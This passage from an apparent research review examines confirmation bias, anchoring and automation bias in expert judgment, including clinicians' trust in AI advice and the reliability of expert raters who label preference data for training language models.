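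In the second experiment, 131 other psychologists made three such choices in a row. The share who picked the confirming option fell from 90% on the first choice to 84% on the second and 77% on the third, so more chances to look for contrary evidence helped a little.

These figures are far above Mendel's 13%, but the two tasks are not comparable. Mendel's psychiatrists could ask for both kinds of evidence, and most did. The American psychologists could choose only one item at a time, so someone who wanted both would have counted as confirming if they chose the supporting item first. The fall to 77% may partly reflect people choosing the opposing evidence later.

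It is also debatable whether the confirming question was the worse one. A psychologist who suspected antisocial personality disorder could ask whether the man had persistently violated the rights of others since the age of 15. This is one of the criteria for the diagnosis, so a "no" would count heavily against it. Neal and colleagues argue that the alternative, asking whether he had a substance use disorder that could explain his symptoms, was more likely to expose a wrong diagnosis. But they also note that the two disorders often occur together, so a "yes" would not rule out antisocial personality disorder. Asking about a central criterion is a sensible test if the psychologist would reconsider the diagnosis after a "no", but the experiment didn't show whether she would.

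The psychologists strongly preferred questions framed around their own hypothesis. The case had no correct diagnosis either, so the experiments can't show that these choices led to errors. In preference data, a similar habit might lead a physician to look up the claims that would support her favourite answer and never check the other answer. In the first experiment, psychologists who did better on three trick questions that invite a hasty answer were less likely to choose the confirming option, but only 11 people chose the other option, so this finding is fragile.

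### Anchoring or confirmation bias?

Suppose two physicians both conclude that a patient's heart failure has worsened, after reading a note that mentions it. One assesses the other evidence fairly but gives the note too much weight. The other quickly accepts the note and orders only tests that could support it. A study that records only final diagnoses can't distinguish the first physician's anchoring from the second's confirmation bias.

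In a 2025 Spanish experiment, a patient's suggested diagnosis influenced physicians, and the researchers attributed the effect to anchoring. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (a vignette is a short written case), object that the researchers had not recorded what the physicians suspected before they saw the suggestion. The suggestion may have shifted the physicians' first impression, or it may have given them a hypothesis that they then tried to confirm.

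Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment with five groups of physicians. Two groups would get a neutral cue, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and two would get a suggested diagnosis. In each pair, one group would write down their own diagnoses before the cue and the other after it. The fifth group would get no cue. The researchers would also record which tests each physician asked for and in what order, because a run of requests for tests that could only support the suggested diagnosis would point to confirmation bias.

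Recording the physician's own view first is the most valuable part of this design. The neutral cue is less convincing. A patient's place in the queue has no bearing on the judgment, like the random access code in the survey of citing authors, so physicians could ignore it and still anchor on a diagnosis. A better comparison would give different physicians different, equally plausible suggestions for the same patient, then track their first impressions and their searches.

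The emergency department study may have measured confirmation bias by the standard that Martínez and Martínez set, despite its title. Physicians searched unevenly, ordering more tests for heart failure and fewer for a clot. But a physician who anchored on the note, and therefore underestimated the risk of a clot, would order the same tests. The records don't include what the physicians believed when they ordered them.

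Recording every step doesn't always distinguish anchoring from confirmation bias. *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* describes software that classed pathologists as anchoring if they entered a diagnosis before a finding and then failed to revise it when the finding didn't support it. That sequence shows that they kept the diagnosis, but they could have done so by explaining the finding away, which would be confirmation bias.

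Some experiments have measured anchoring and confirmation bias separately. The American psychologists saw the same symptoms in one of two orders. The order had no reliable effect on their initial diagnosis, but nearly all of them then chose the confirming question. In *Biased Thinking in the Face of Uncertainty*, Bondevik and Frotvedt (2018) varied the order of symptoms for 128 Norwegian medical students, tracked what the students looked for and how they interpreted it, and found neither bias. Both experiments tested the order of symptoms, which is a much weaker cue than a colleague or patient naming a disease.

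In preference data, the two biases can also merge. A physician with no opinion may adopt the user's premise as her working hypothesis and then check the answers in a way that favours it. Her preference then looks like self-agreement, even though she had no belief before reading the prompt. Asking for her belief only after she had read the prompt would not reveal that it came from the user.

### What reviews of past errors miss

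Hospitals often look for these biases by reviewing cases that went wrong. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, describe a study of patients who were sent from emergency departments to ordinary wards but needed intensive care within 48 hours. The study's researchers reported that anchoring was the most prominent bias in the 2019 cases and that confirmation bias was present in 55.6% of the 2020 cases.

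We can't tell from a figure like 55.6% how much harm confirmation bias does, because nobody knows how often physicians reasoned the same way and were right. The reviewers also know how the case ended, which makes the warning signs easier to see. Even specialists in diagnostic error often disagree about which biases a case contains, according to work cited by Martínez and Martínez.

Mendel's experiment shows how misleading such a review could be. Of the 31 psychiatrists who ended with the wrong diagnosis, only seven had searched in a confirming way. But nearly all had started with that diagnosis, so someone reading only their notes might blame anchoring or confirmation bias in every case. Reviews can still find problems worth testing, such as a form that displays an earlier diagnosis too prominently. To estimate how often a bias causes errors, researchers would also have to examine cases that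 went well, without telling the reviewers which cases those were.

### When the expert knows who is paying

Besides a suggested diagnosis, experts may also respond to what they think their employer wants. Murrie and colleagues (2013) had forensic psychologists and psychiatrists score the same offenders' files for risk, telling some that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores.

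Neal and colleagues, who include Murrie, cite this experiment as an example of a medium-to-large effect of context. Their own study did not find a context effect, as psychologists gave similar first diagnoses whether a court or an employer had referred the man. One plausible reason is that a court asking for an assessment, unlike a prosecutor, has no obvious preferred answer.

Expert raters may favour the companies that pay them. A physician might score an answer more generously if she knows it came from her client's model, or if a drug company is paying her to rate answers about its own drug. Hiding the source of each answer removes much of this risk. In ordinary preference data, both answers often come from the client's own models, so the rater has no reason to favour either one.

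She may still guess that the client wants satisfied users, and give agreeable answers the benefit of the doubt. Murrie and colleagues did not test anything like this, and a rater told to look for errors might instead become too critical. But if a whole panel makes the same guess, all of its ratings will be biased towards agreeable answers.

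## Do experts trust AI output more when it matches their own judgment?

Professionals usually trust a machine's recommendation more when it fits what they already think. They also accept many wrong recommendations, which looks like the opposite error. Which error they make depends partly on whether they had their own answer before seeing the machine's.

### Advice that fits

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental-health practitioners and psychology students written cases with assessments and triage advice from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the advice more readily when it matched their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that differed from their judgment. That scepticism is reasonable if they are right more often than the AI, but otherwise harmful.

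*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports a similar experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read about up to three invented crimes and, for each one, chose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI recommended one of the two places. The researchers had interviewed police officers to find out which place would seem natural. For example, people who rob cash machines almost always escape by motorway, so the natural choice was the place near the motorway.

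On a seven-point scale, officers trusted advice that matched their own judgment about 0.38 points more than advice that didn't (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), or roughly a third of a standard deviation. Advice that didn't match still averaged 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, both above the midpoint, so Selten and colleagues overstate the result when they write that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the advice, so a gap of 0.38 points would correspond to only about 10% higher odds.

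Adding a short explanation to the advice did not significantly affect trust. But the confidence interval runs from 0.13 points lower to 0.40 points higher, so explanations could matter as much as whether the advice matched the officers' own judgment. Neither place was objectively correct, so we can't tell whether the officers' preference for matching advice led to mistakes.

### When the AI repeats the expert's mistake

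In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Each question had a right answer. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with a real AI model's prediction on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and much less reliable on the rest.

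The researchers then took the cases where both of an expert's estimates were off by more than five percentage points. They estimated how much the first estimate and the AI's prediction each contributed to the second.

| | AI close to the expert's first estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 78 | 139 |
| Weight of the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of the AI's prediction | 0.60 | 0.43 |
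| Reliance on the AI (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Confidence in the second estimate (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Experts gave the AI more weight when its error was in the same direction as theirs and within 15 points of it, and they felt surer of the wrong answer. Rosbach and colleagues call this false confirmation.

The weights probably exaggerate the effect. When two numbers are close together, it is hard to tell which one influenced a third. The researchers also required the AI to be wrong in the first group but not in the second, so the groups differ in more than distance. The simpler measure of reliance differs by only 0.06. The gap in confidence is larger, but images on which the expert and the AI disagree may just be harder.

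The experts had a ten-second timer for half of the images, and their reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 without it to 0.55 with it. Rosbach and colleagues had expected the timer to strengthen confirmation bias, but it seemed to weaken it. Each extra point between the AI's prediction and the expert's first estimate left the final estimate 0.65 points further from the AI without the timer and 0.56 points further with it. However, the effect of that distance would also shrink if experts gave the AI more weight on every image, whether or not it agreed with them. The timer may therefore have increased automation bias without changing confirmation bias.

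Experts can also have good reason to trust an AI more when it agrees with them. Suppose an expert and an AI each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time, and the expert should be more confident in the answer.

Now suppose the AI learned from experts like her and repeats half of her mistakes, while still being right 80% of the time overall. They are both right on 70% of questions and both wrong on 10%. When they agree, they are right only 87.5% of the time, and the errors that neither catches have more than doubled. The expert can't see this from any single case. For example, a language model trained on the psychiatric literature when researchers still believed that 5-HTTLPR was linked to depression would probably have agreed with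 most psychiatrists about it.

Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the physicians revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors in the study. The physicians were already wrong before they saw the AI's answer, so this doesn't show that the AI caused those errors, but it did fail to correct them.

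### Accepting advice that is wrong

Researchers can measure automation bias by planting errors in AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations on three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%.

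Those averages include three cases on which both groups had unaltered advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the gap in first-choice diagnoses on those cases was about 29 points. That is large, especially since only about 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician. But no group worked without advice, so part of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than from following bad advice.

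The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an even larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The share of correct ratings was lower when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right, falling from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were always right, so the radiologists had some reason to trust the later ones.

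Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians evidence that could have exposed an AI's mistake. The AI had supposedly classified 60 fictional patients as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug. Physicians decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both sensitivity groups. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

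| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rated effectiveness for "high sensitivity" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's rated effectiveness for "low sensitivity" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

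The physicians' trust in the classification, a form of automation bias, also led them to search for evidence in a way that tended to confirm it. In the second experiment, they left only six or seven of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated on average, so they had few chances to see that these patients recovered just as often without the drug.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the invented disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was reliable. This is a better justification for their early treatment decisions than for their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

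### When does each error appear?

One experiment measured both errors in the same people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. After answering alone, the physicians saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then revise their own answer.

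Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who were wrong adopted the model's correct answer 64% of the time, and physicians who were right kept their answer against wrong advice 65% of the time. So they were neither simply stubborn nor simply deferential. Much depended on whether they thought that at least one source supported the model's answer:

| Physicians who gave up their first answer | Model right, physician wrong | Model wrong, physician right |
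|---|---|---|
| Thought a source supported the model | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Thought no source supported the model | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) |

A source that seemed to support a wrong answer was almost as persuasive as one that supported a right answer. But the numbers for wrong advice are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so a physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably.

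On another 44 occasions, the physician and the model were both wrong, and none of those physicians ended up with the right answer. This fits Rosenbacke's finding, although the model had given them no correct answer to switch to.

Answering first probably helped Chanda's physicians resist wrong advice. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this more directly with 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. But they deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own, particularly when it came with an explanation from a language model. Forming a view first gives experts something to compare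 the advice with, which helps protect them from the AI's mistakes but can also make it easier for them to keep a wrong answer of their own.

Certainty helps an expert resist wrong advice, but it also makes her harder to correct, as with the British family physicians who kept first diagnoses they felt sure of. Knowledge is more useful because it helps her tell good advice from bad. In Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, each evaluated 21 AI recommendations. The difference in trust between right and wrong recommendations was larger among clinicians with more than ten years of experience and among those with more general self-confidence. Choudhury and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory.

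Hard cases seem to make automation bias more likely. Choudhury's clinicians trusted the AI less on cases they found difficult, but the difference in their trust between right and wrong advice also shrank. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that users defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. A short deadline, such as Rosbach's timer, may have a similar effect because it leaves less time for checking. These conditions often occur together. A junior radiologist with a difficult scan, for example, is likely to be unsure, slow to form a view and unable to check the AI. It is therefore difficult to say how much each condition contributes.

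### Knowing that an AI wrote it

Experts may also judge a text differently because they think an AI wrote it. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023), 83 psychiatrists and psychiatry residents read clinical notes about an invented patient with depression. They rated treatment recommendations and summaries of the notes, which they believed came from either an AI or the patient's own psychiatrist. The texts were identical under both labels. On a five-point scale, the summaries averaged 3.07 with the AI label and 3.48 with the psychiatrist label.

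The penalty for the AI label was smaller when participants rated a summary's accuracy than when they rated its usefulness. Correct recommendations scored about half a point lower when labelled as AI-generated, but wrong ones scored about the same with either label. Maslej and colleagues suggest that people use the label as a shortcut and rely on it less when they have to check the content. That is plausible, but wrong recommendations scored below 2 with either label, so they had little room to fall. Participants also had some reason to prefer the psychiatrist, because a treating psychiatrist knows things about the patient that aren't in the notes.

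An AI label can have the opposite effect on experts' decisions. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 Greek teachers. Each saw a student's work, a checklist of what was right and wrong in it, and a suggested grade of five out of ten, attributed to either an AI or a colleague. When the work deserved an eight, teachers' final grades were 22% further from the correct grade if they thought the five came from an AI rather than a colleague. When the work deserved a two, the label made no difference.

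Experts' stated opinions of AI output are a poor guide to how much it influences them. The teachers rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, but followed its harsh grades more closely. Choudhury's clinicians trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Maslej and colleagues cite a study of psychiatrists who rated wrong treatment advice as less useful and still made worse decisions after seeing it.

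### From taking advice to choosing between answers

An expert comparing two model answers usually knows that a machine wrote both, so her general trust in or distrust of AI should affect both about equally and not change her choice. The penalty that Maslej and colleagues found would matter mainly if one answer seemed to come from a person.

Self-agreement, a preference for output that matches the expert's own judgment, doesn't cancel in this way, because often only one of the answers matches it. The experiments on advice give good reason to expect self-agreement from expert raters, but less guidance about its size. Selten's 0.38 points describe trust in a single recommendation, so we can't infer from them how often an officer would choose that recommendation over a rival.

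Chanda's experiment is the closest to a choice between answers, and its result is fairly encouraging. Physicians who started with a wrong answer accepted the correction 64% of the time. In the earlier invented example of self-agreement, raters who shared the user's error chose the correction only 18% of the time. However, the physicians saw no argument for their mistake. A rater comparing two answers may see a fluent argument for her own error beside the correction, which would probably make her harder to persuade.

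These experiments also included no users with their own opinions, so they provide little evidence on whether experts defer to users. A rater sees a false premise in a prompt early, as the experts saw the AI's classification, but she may trust a layperson's claim much less than a medical AI's.

Automation bias could still affect a rater who compares two answers. If both contain the same error, she may take their agreement as confirmation, even though answers from the same model are likely to share mistakes. Automation bias would also occur in its ordinary form if the rating software suggested a label or a winner.

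When the answers conflict, the likely mistake depends on how well the expert knows the topic. A cardiologist reading about a drug she prescribes every week will probably favour the answer that matches her practice, even if the guidelines have changed. On a rare disease, she may have no prior view, and a wrong answer with a convincing source could persuade her.

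## What happens when experts label data and rate model answers?

Experts who rate model answers often disagree, even when they share a profession and a scoring guide. They also tend to accept labels a machine has already filled in. Both findings matter for preference data, but neither shows that experts favour answers because those answers match their own beliefs.

### Three psychiatrists, one scoring guide

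In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to invented messages about mental health. The messages covered problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD, and varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote the answers, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each one.

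The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the scoring guide and discussing their differences. Then they worked alone, scoring every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries (being clear about an AI's limits) | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
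| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 means poor reliability and one above 0.60 means good reliability. A single psychiatrist's scores had poor reliability on every quality, including correctness, and averaging the three psychiatrists' scores didn't raise reliability to good on any of them.

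The ICCs may well be low partly because the four modern models produced many answers of similar quality. An ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, so it falls when the answers are similar in quality, even if the raters are just as careful. In absolute terms, a typical score was about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average.

Jafari and colleagues stress that psychiatrists disagreed most where a bad answer could do the most damage. Scores deviated from the average by 0.598 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and by 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The deviation for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations was 0.602, slightly higher than for suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much smaller than some of the gaps between individual psychiatrists.

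The largest difference in average scores was 1.69 points, on boundaries, where psychiatrist A gave an average of 3.82 and psychiatrist C gave 2.13. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

Interviews afterwards showed that C gave a high score for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

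The experts also had different priorities. A put safety first and usually passed answers that avoided harm, so A's scores were the highest overall. B cared most about whether the user would stay engaged and seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could drive someone away. C emphasised cultural context, because advice that suits one community may be wrong for another.

Jafari and colleagues also conclude that C saw more potential for harm than the others did, but this is doubtful. They describe 5 as the best score on every quality, but later say that high scores on the two harm scales mean more harm. C gave the highest scores on both scales, so if the first description is right, C thought the answers were safer than the others did.

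### What an average builds in

Suppose a user writes that he wants to die. Answer X gives a crisis number, says that it comes from an AI, and stops. Answer Y responds warmly, asks what has happened, and mentions a helpline at the end. Three psychiatrists with outlooks like those above might score them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Outlook | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-first | 5 | 4 |
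| Engagement-centred | 2 | 5 |
| Culturally informed | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.67 |

The answers tie on average score, so a fourth psychiatrist would decide the result. A second safety-first psychiatrist would make X the winner by 4.0 to 3.75, while a second engagement-centred one would make Y the winner by 4.0 to 3.25. The choice of psychiatrist would therefore reverse the preference used to train the reward model, without any new knowledge about suicide prevention. The result also depends on how the ratings are pooled, since a majority vote among the original three psychiatrists picks X by two to one.

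Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice. They object that the average may not match any psychiatrist's real judgment, which isn't a serious fault by itself, since a fair compromise often matches nobody's first choice. The bigger problem is that the mix of outlooks depends on whom the company hired, and its developers may not know what that mix is.

An experiment with lay raters suggests that such choices affect trained models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. How the ratings were combined had a larger effect, as keeping every individual rating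 reduced toxic output about 53% more than training on the majority verdict did.

However, Jafari's psychiatrists scored answers rather than choosing between them, and some of their disagreement would disappear in preference data. If C is stricter than A by the same amount on every answer, both will choose the same winner from any pair. C also gave nearly every answer a 2 on boundaries, so boundaries would rarely affect C's choice. The psychiatrists would choose different winners only if they ranked the two answers in opposite orders, as in the invented example.

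The same caution applies to Krippendorff's alpha, another measure in the study, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was −0.20 for boundaries, which Jafari and colleagues describe as worse than chance. But if one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be far below zero even though both raters ranked every pair of answers the same way.

### Disagreement without confirmation bias

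C seems to have applied a strict rule to every answer when scoring boundaries. If confirmation bias were at work, C would overlook a missing reminder in answers that supported C's views and penalize it in the rest. Jafari and colleagues can't tell whether anything like this happened, because they didn't vary the user's opinion or record the psychiatrists' beliefs before rating began.

The researchers acknowledge that the psychiatrists' existing opinions about using AI for mental health support probably influenced their standards. This is closer to self-agreement, though it concerns values more than facts. A psychiatrist can prefer answers that fit her clinical philosophy and still check every answer with equal care.

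Raters may also disagree because they imagine different users, as B said in the interviews. Two psychiatrists with identical beliefs could score the same answer differently if one pictured a lonely teenager and the other a middle-aged man with a supportive family.

Individual experts may also be inconsistent, but each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so this can't be checked. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, had experts rescore some business proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. All the reported shares are multiples of one-eighth, so as few as eight scores could have produced them. Even so, some of the disagreement between two experts may come from inconsistency in each expert's own scoring.

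Lin and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with interviews. They tried to get a language model to reproduce the scores of nine individual experts. Adding an expert's own written criteria to a description of her background made the model less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts had written the criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. But the model was small (8 billion parameters) and may have made poor use of the extra text.

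Some disagreement is clearly more than noise. In a related study, *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,100 expert scores for 307 product ideas. Alpha was often close to zero. Among experts in material chemistry, for example, it ranged from −0.28 for technical validity to 0.46 for innovativeness. Yet a language model that had seen an expert's own past scores generally predicted her new ones better than a model that had seen other experts' scores. So the experts must have had some stable habits, though these could be as simple as scoring strictly.

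Hirota and colleagues add that the experts agreed more about which ideas belonged in the better half. They measured the overlap between two experts' top halves by dividing the number of ideas both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. Some of the reported values are between 0.33 and 0.43, which is close to the overlap of about 0.33 that two experts would have if they picked their halves at random.

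### What large expert datasets record

The best-documented large dataset is HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations for testing models. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether a model's answer met a single written criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians said "met" 77% of the time. If they had answered at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on about 35% of cases, so they did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

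HealthBench reports a lower range for agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%. The two figures probably differ because HealthBench's measure gives as much weight to the rarer "not met" verdicts as to the more common "met" ones.

Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated the sources of variation in the verdicts. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of it, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. These physicians seem to have differed from one another far less than Jafari's psychiatrists did, probably because a rater's general strictness affects a yes-or-no answer about one criterion less than a five-point score for empathy.

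The 2.4% measures only whether some physicians are more lenient than others overall, so it doesn't rule out self-agreement. Suppose one physician favours answers that recommend a certain drug and another favours answers that advise against it. If both passed 77% of answers, their opposing beliefs would be hidden in the 81.8%.

Missing information seems to cause more disagreement among physicians than medical uncertainty does. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation left out relevant context or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed on 13.4% when the only uncertainty was medical, and on 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. This supports B's point that raters imagine different users. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, most of which remains unexplained.

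According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, language models generated most of HealthBench's conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria. The physicians therefore mostly judged answers to questions they hadn't written. A physician's mistaken belief could still enter the benchmark through a criterion she wrote, and every later grader would then apply that criterion. Each record that Borgohain and Mariathas describe contains the conversation, the answer, the criterion, the verdict and an anonymous number for the physician, but not what she believed about the medical question.

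Agreement rates for other datasets are hard to compare. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank research reports on computer science, and two experts agreed on 55% of comparisons. The figure is 82.9% if it counts as half an agreement when one expert picks a winner and the other calls a tie. They collected rates from similar projects, including 68% for OpenScholar, which used questions written by experts, and 84% for ResearchQA, which used synthetic questions. They also found that experts agree less when the competing systems are close in quality, so a low rate may be due more to the answers than to the experts.

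### Correcting a label that is already there

Companies can save experts' time by having them check a machine's labels instead of labeling from scratch. The risk is anchoring. Berzak, Huang and colleagues measured it in grammatical analysis in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016). In this kind of analysis, annotators mark each word's part of speech and its grammatical link to another word, which programs called parsers can do automatically.

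The five annotators were MIT students majoring or minoring in linguistics, who had trained for two months and annotated for five. For each of 360 sentences, one annotator wrote an analysis from scratch and a second corrected it. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The annotators making corrections didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the analysis. Berzak and colleagues then used each corrected version as the answer key for grading both parsers.

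| Answer key | Turbo's accuracy | RBG's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human analysis | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

Each parser was more accurate on the key made from its own output than on the other two, because the annotators had left many of its choices in place.

Some of those choices may have been acceptable alternatives. To check, the fifth annotator ranked the versions wherever they differed, without knowing their origin, and preferred the human-based one 57% to 64% of the time. That figure was 74% to 85% where annotators had approved a choice that only one parser made, and 52% to 58% where both parsers had made the same choice. Anchoring therefore did the most harm when annotators approved errors specific to one parser.

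Language models' suggestions can have an even larger effect on crowdworkers. In Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, crowdworkers chose themes for quotations from community conversations about COVID-19. The majority verdict of five workers included 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested when the workers hadn't seen the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they had. The number of quotations given the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19. Workers who saw the suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident.

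Labels influenced by a model's suggestions can make that model look much better than it is. GPT-4's accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against the labels it had influenced. Showing all raters the same suggestions also raises inter-rater reliability, so high agreement on a panel may be a sign of anchoring.

Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether domain experts would resist better. A smaller, earlier experiment suggests they may not. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels on the screen. Average agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.44 when the experts worked alone to 0.72 when they could see its labels.

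Agreement rose for all four experts, but by very different amounts. It rose by only 0.03 for one expert and by 0.55 for another, who had been interrupted throughout the task. With four people and no answer key, the experiment can't show how much experts usually anchor or whether their labels got worse. An earlier stage gives some reason for concern, because two experts who listed topics with GPT-4's help ended with 12, mostly GPT-4's own, while the two who worked without it ended with 27. The final list that all four agreed on included five topics GPT-4 had missed, among them policing and surveillance.

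Experts may also give up a verdict they have reached. Hwang and colleagues showed experts a language model's reasons for disagreeing with them about whether a passage was relevant. The experts insisted on their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. Otherwise they switched or accepted the model's verdict as a reasonable alternative. Experts who had written the questions switched less often and more often called the matter subjective. They also knew the topics better, so the difference doesn't show that writing the questions made them more attached to their verdicts.

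### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies both varied the view stated in the prompt and recorded the expert's own belief. Without both, researchers can't tell whether experts favor an answer because it agrees with the user, because it agrees with their own belief, or because they honestly differ in their standards.

A fairly simple experiment could test for these biases. Physicians would first say whether they believed each of a series of medical claims. Some weeks later, they would choose between an answer that supports each claim and an equally well-written answer that rejects it. The user would assert the claim for some physicians, deny it for others, and just ask about it for the rest. Choices that changed with the user's opinion would point to user-agreement or anchoring, and choices that matched a physician's own earlier answer would point to self-agreement.

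Claims that many physicians get wrong would be the most informative, because when a physician's belief is true, she makes the same choice whether she prefers the answer she agrees with or the accurate one.

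## Are experts less biased than lay raters?

Many of the experiments that found bias in referees, judges and physicians had no lay comparison group, so they can't show that experts are as biased as crowdworkers. More encouraging results have the same limitation. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study lowered their confidence after failed replications, but nobody gave the same evidence to lay people.

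Studies comparing people with different levels of expertise have mixed results. Training seems to reduce some biases on tasks within a person's field but does little outside it. People who merely feel like experts may be harder to persuade than people who don't.

### Judges, lawyers and the public

The best evidence that expertise protects against bias comes from Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*. They gave the same two legal problems to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the American public, and asked everyone to rule as a judge would.

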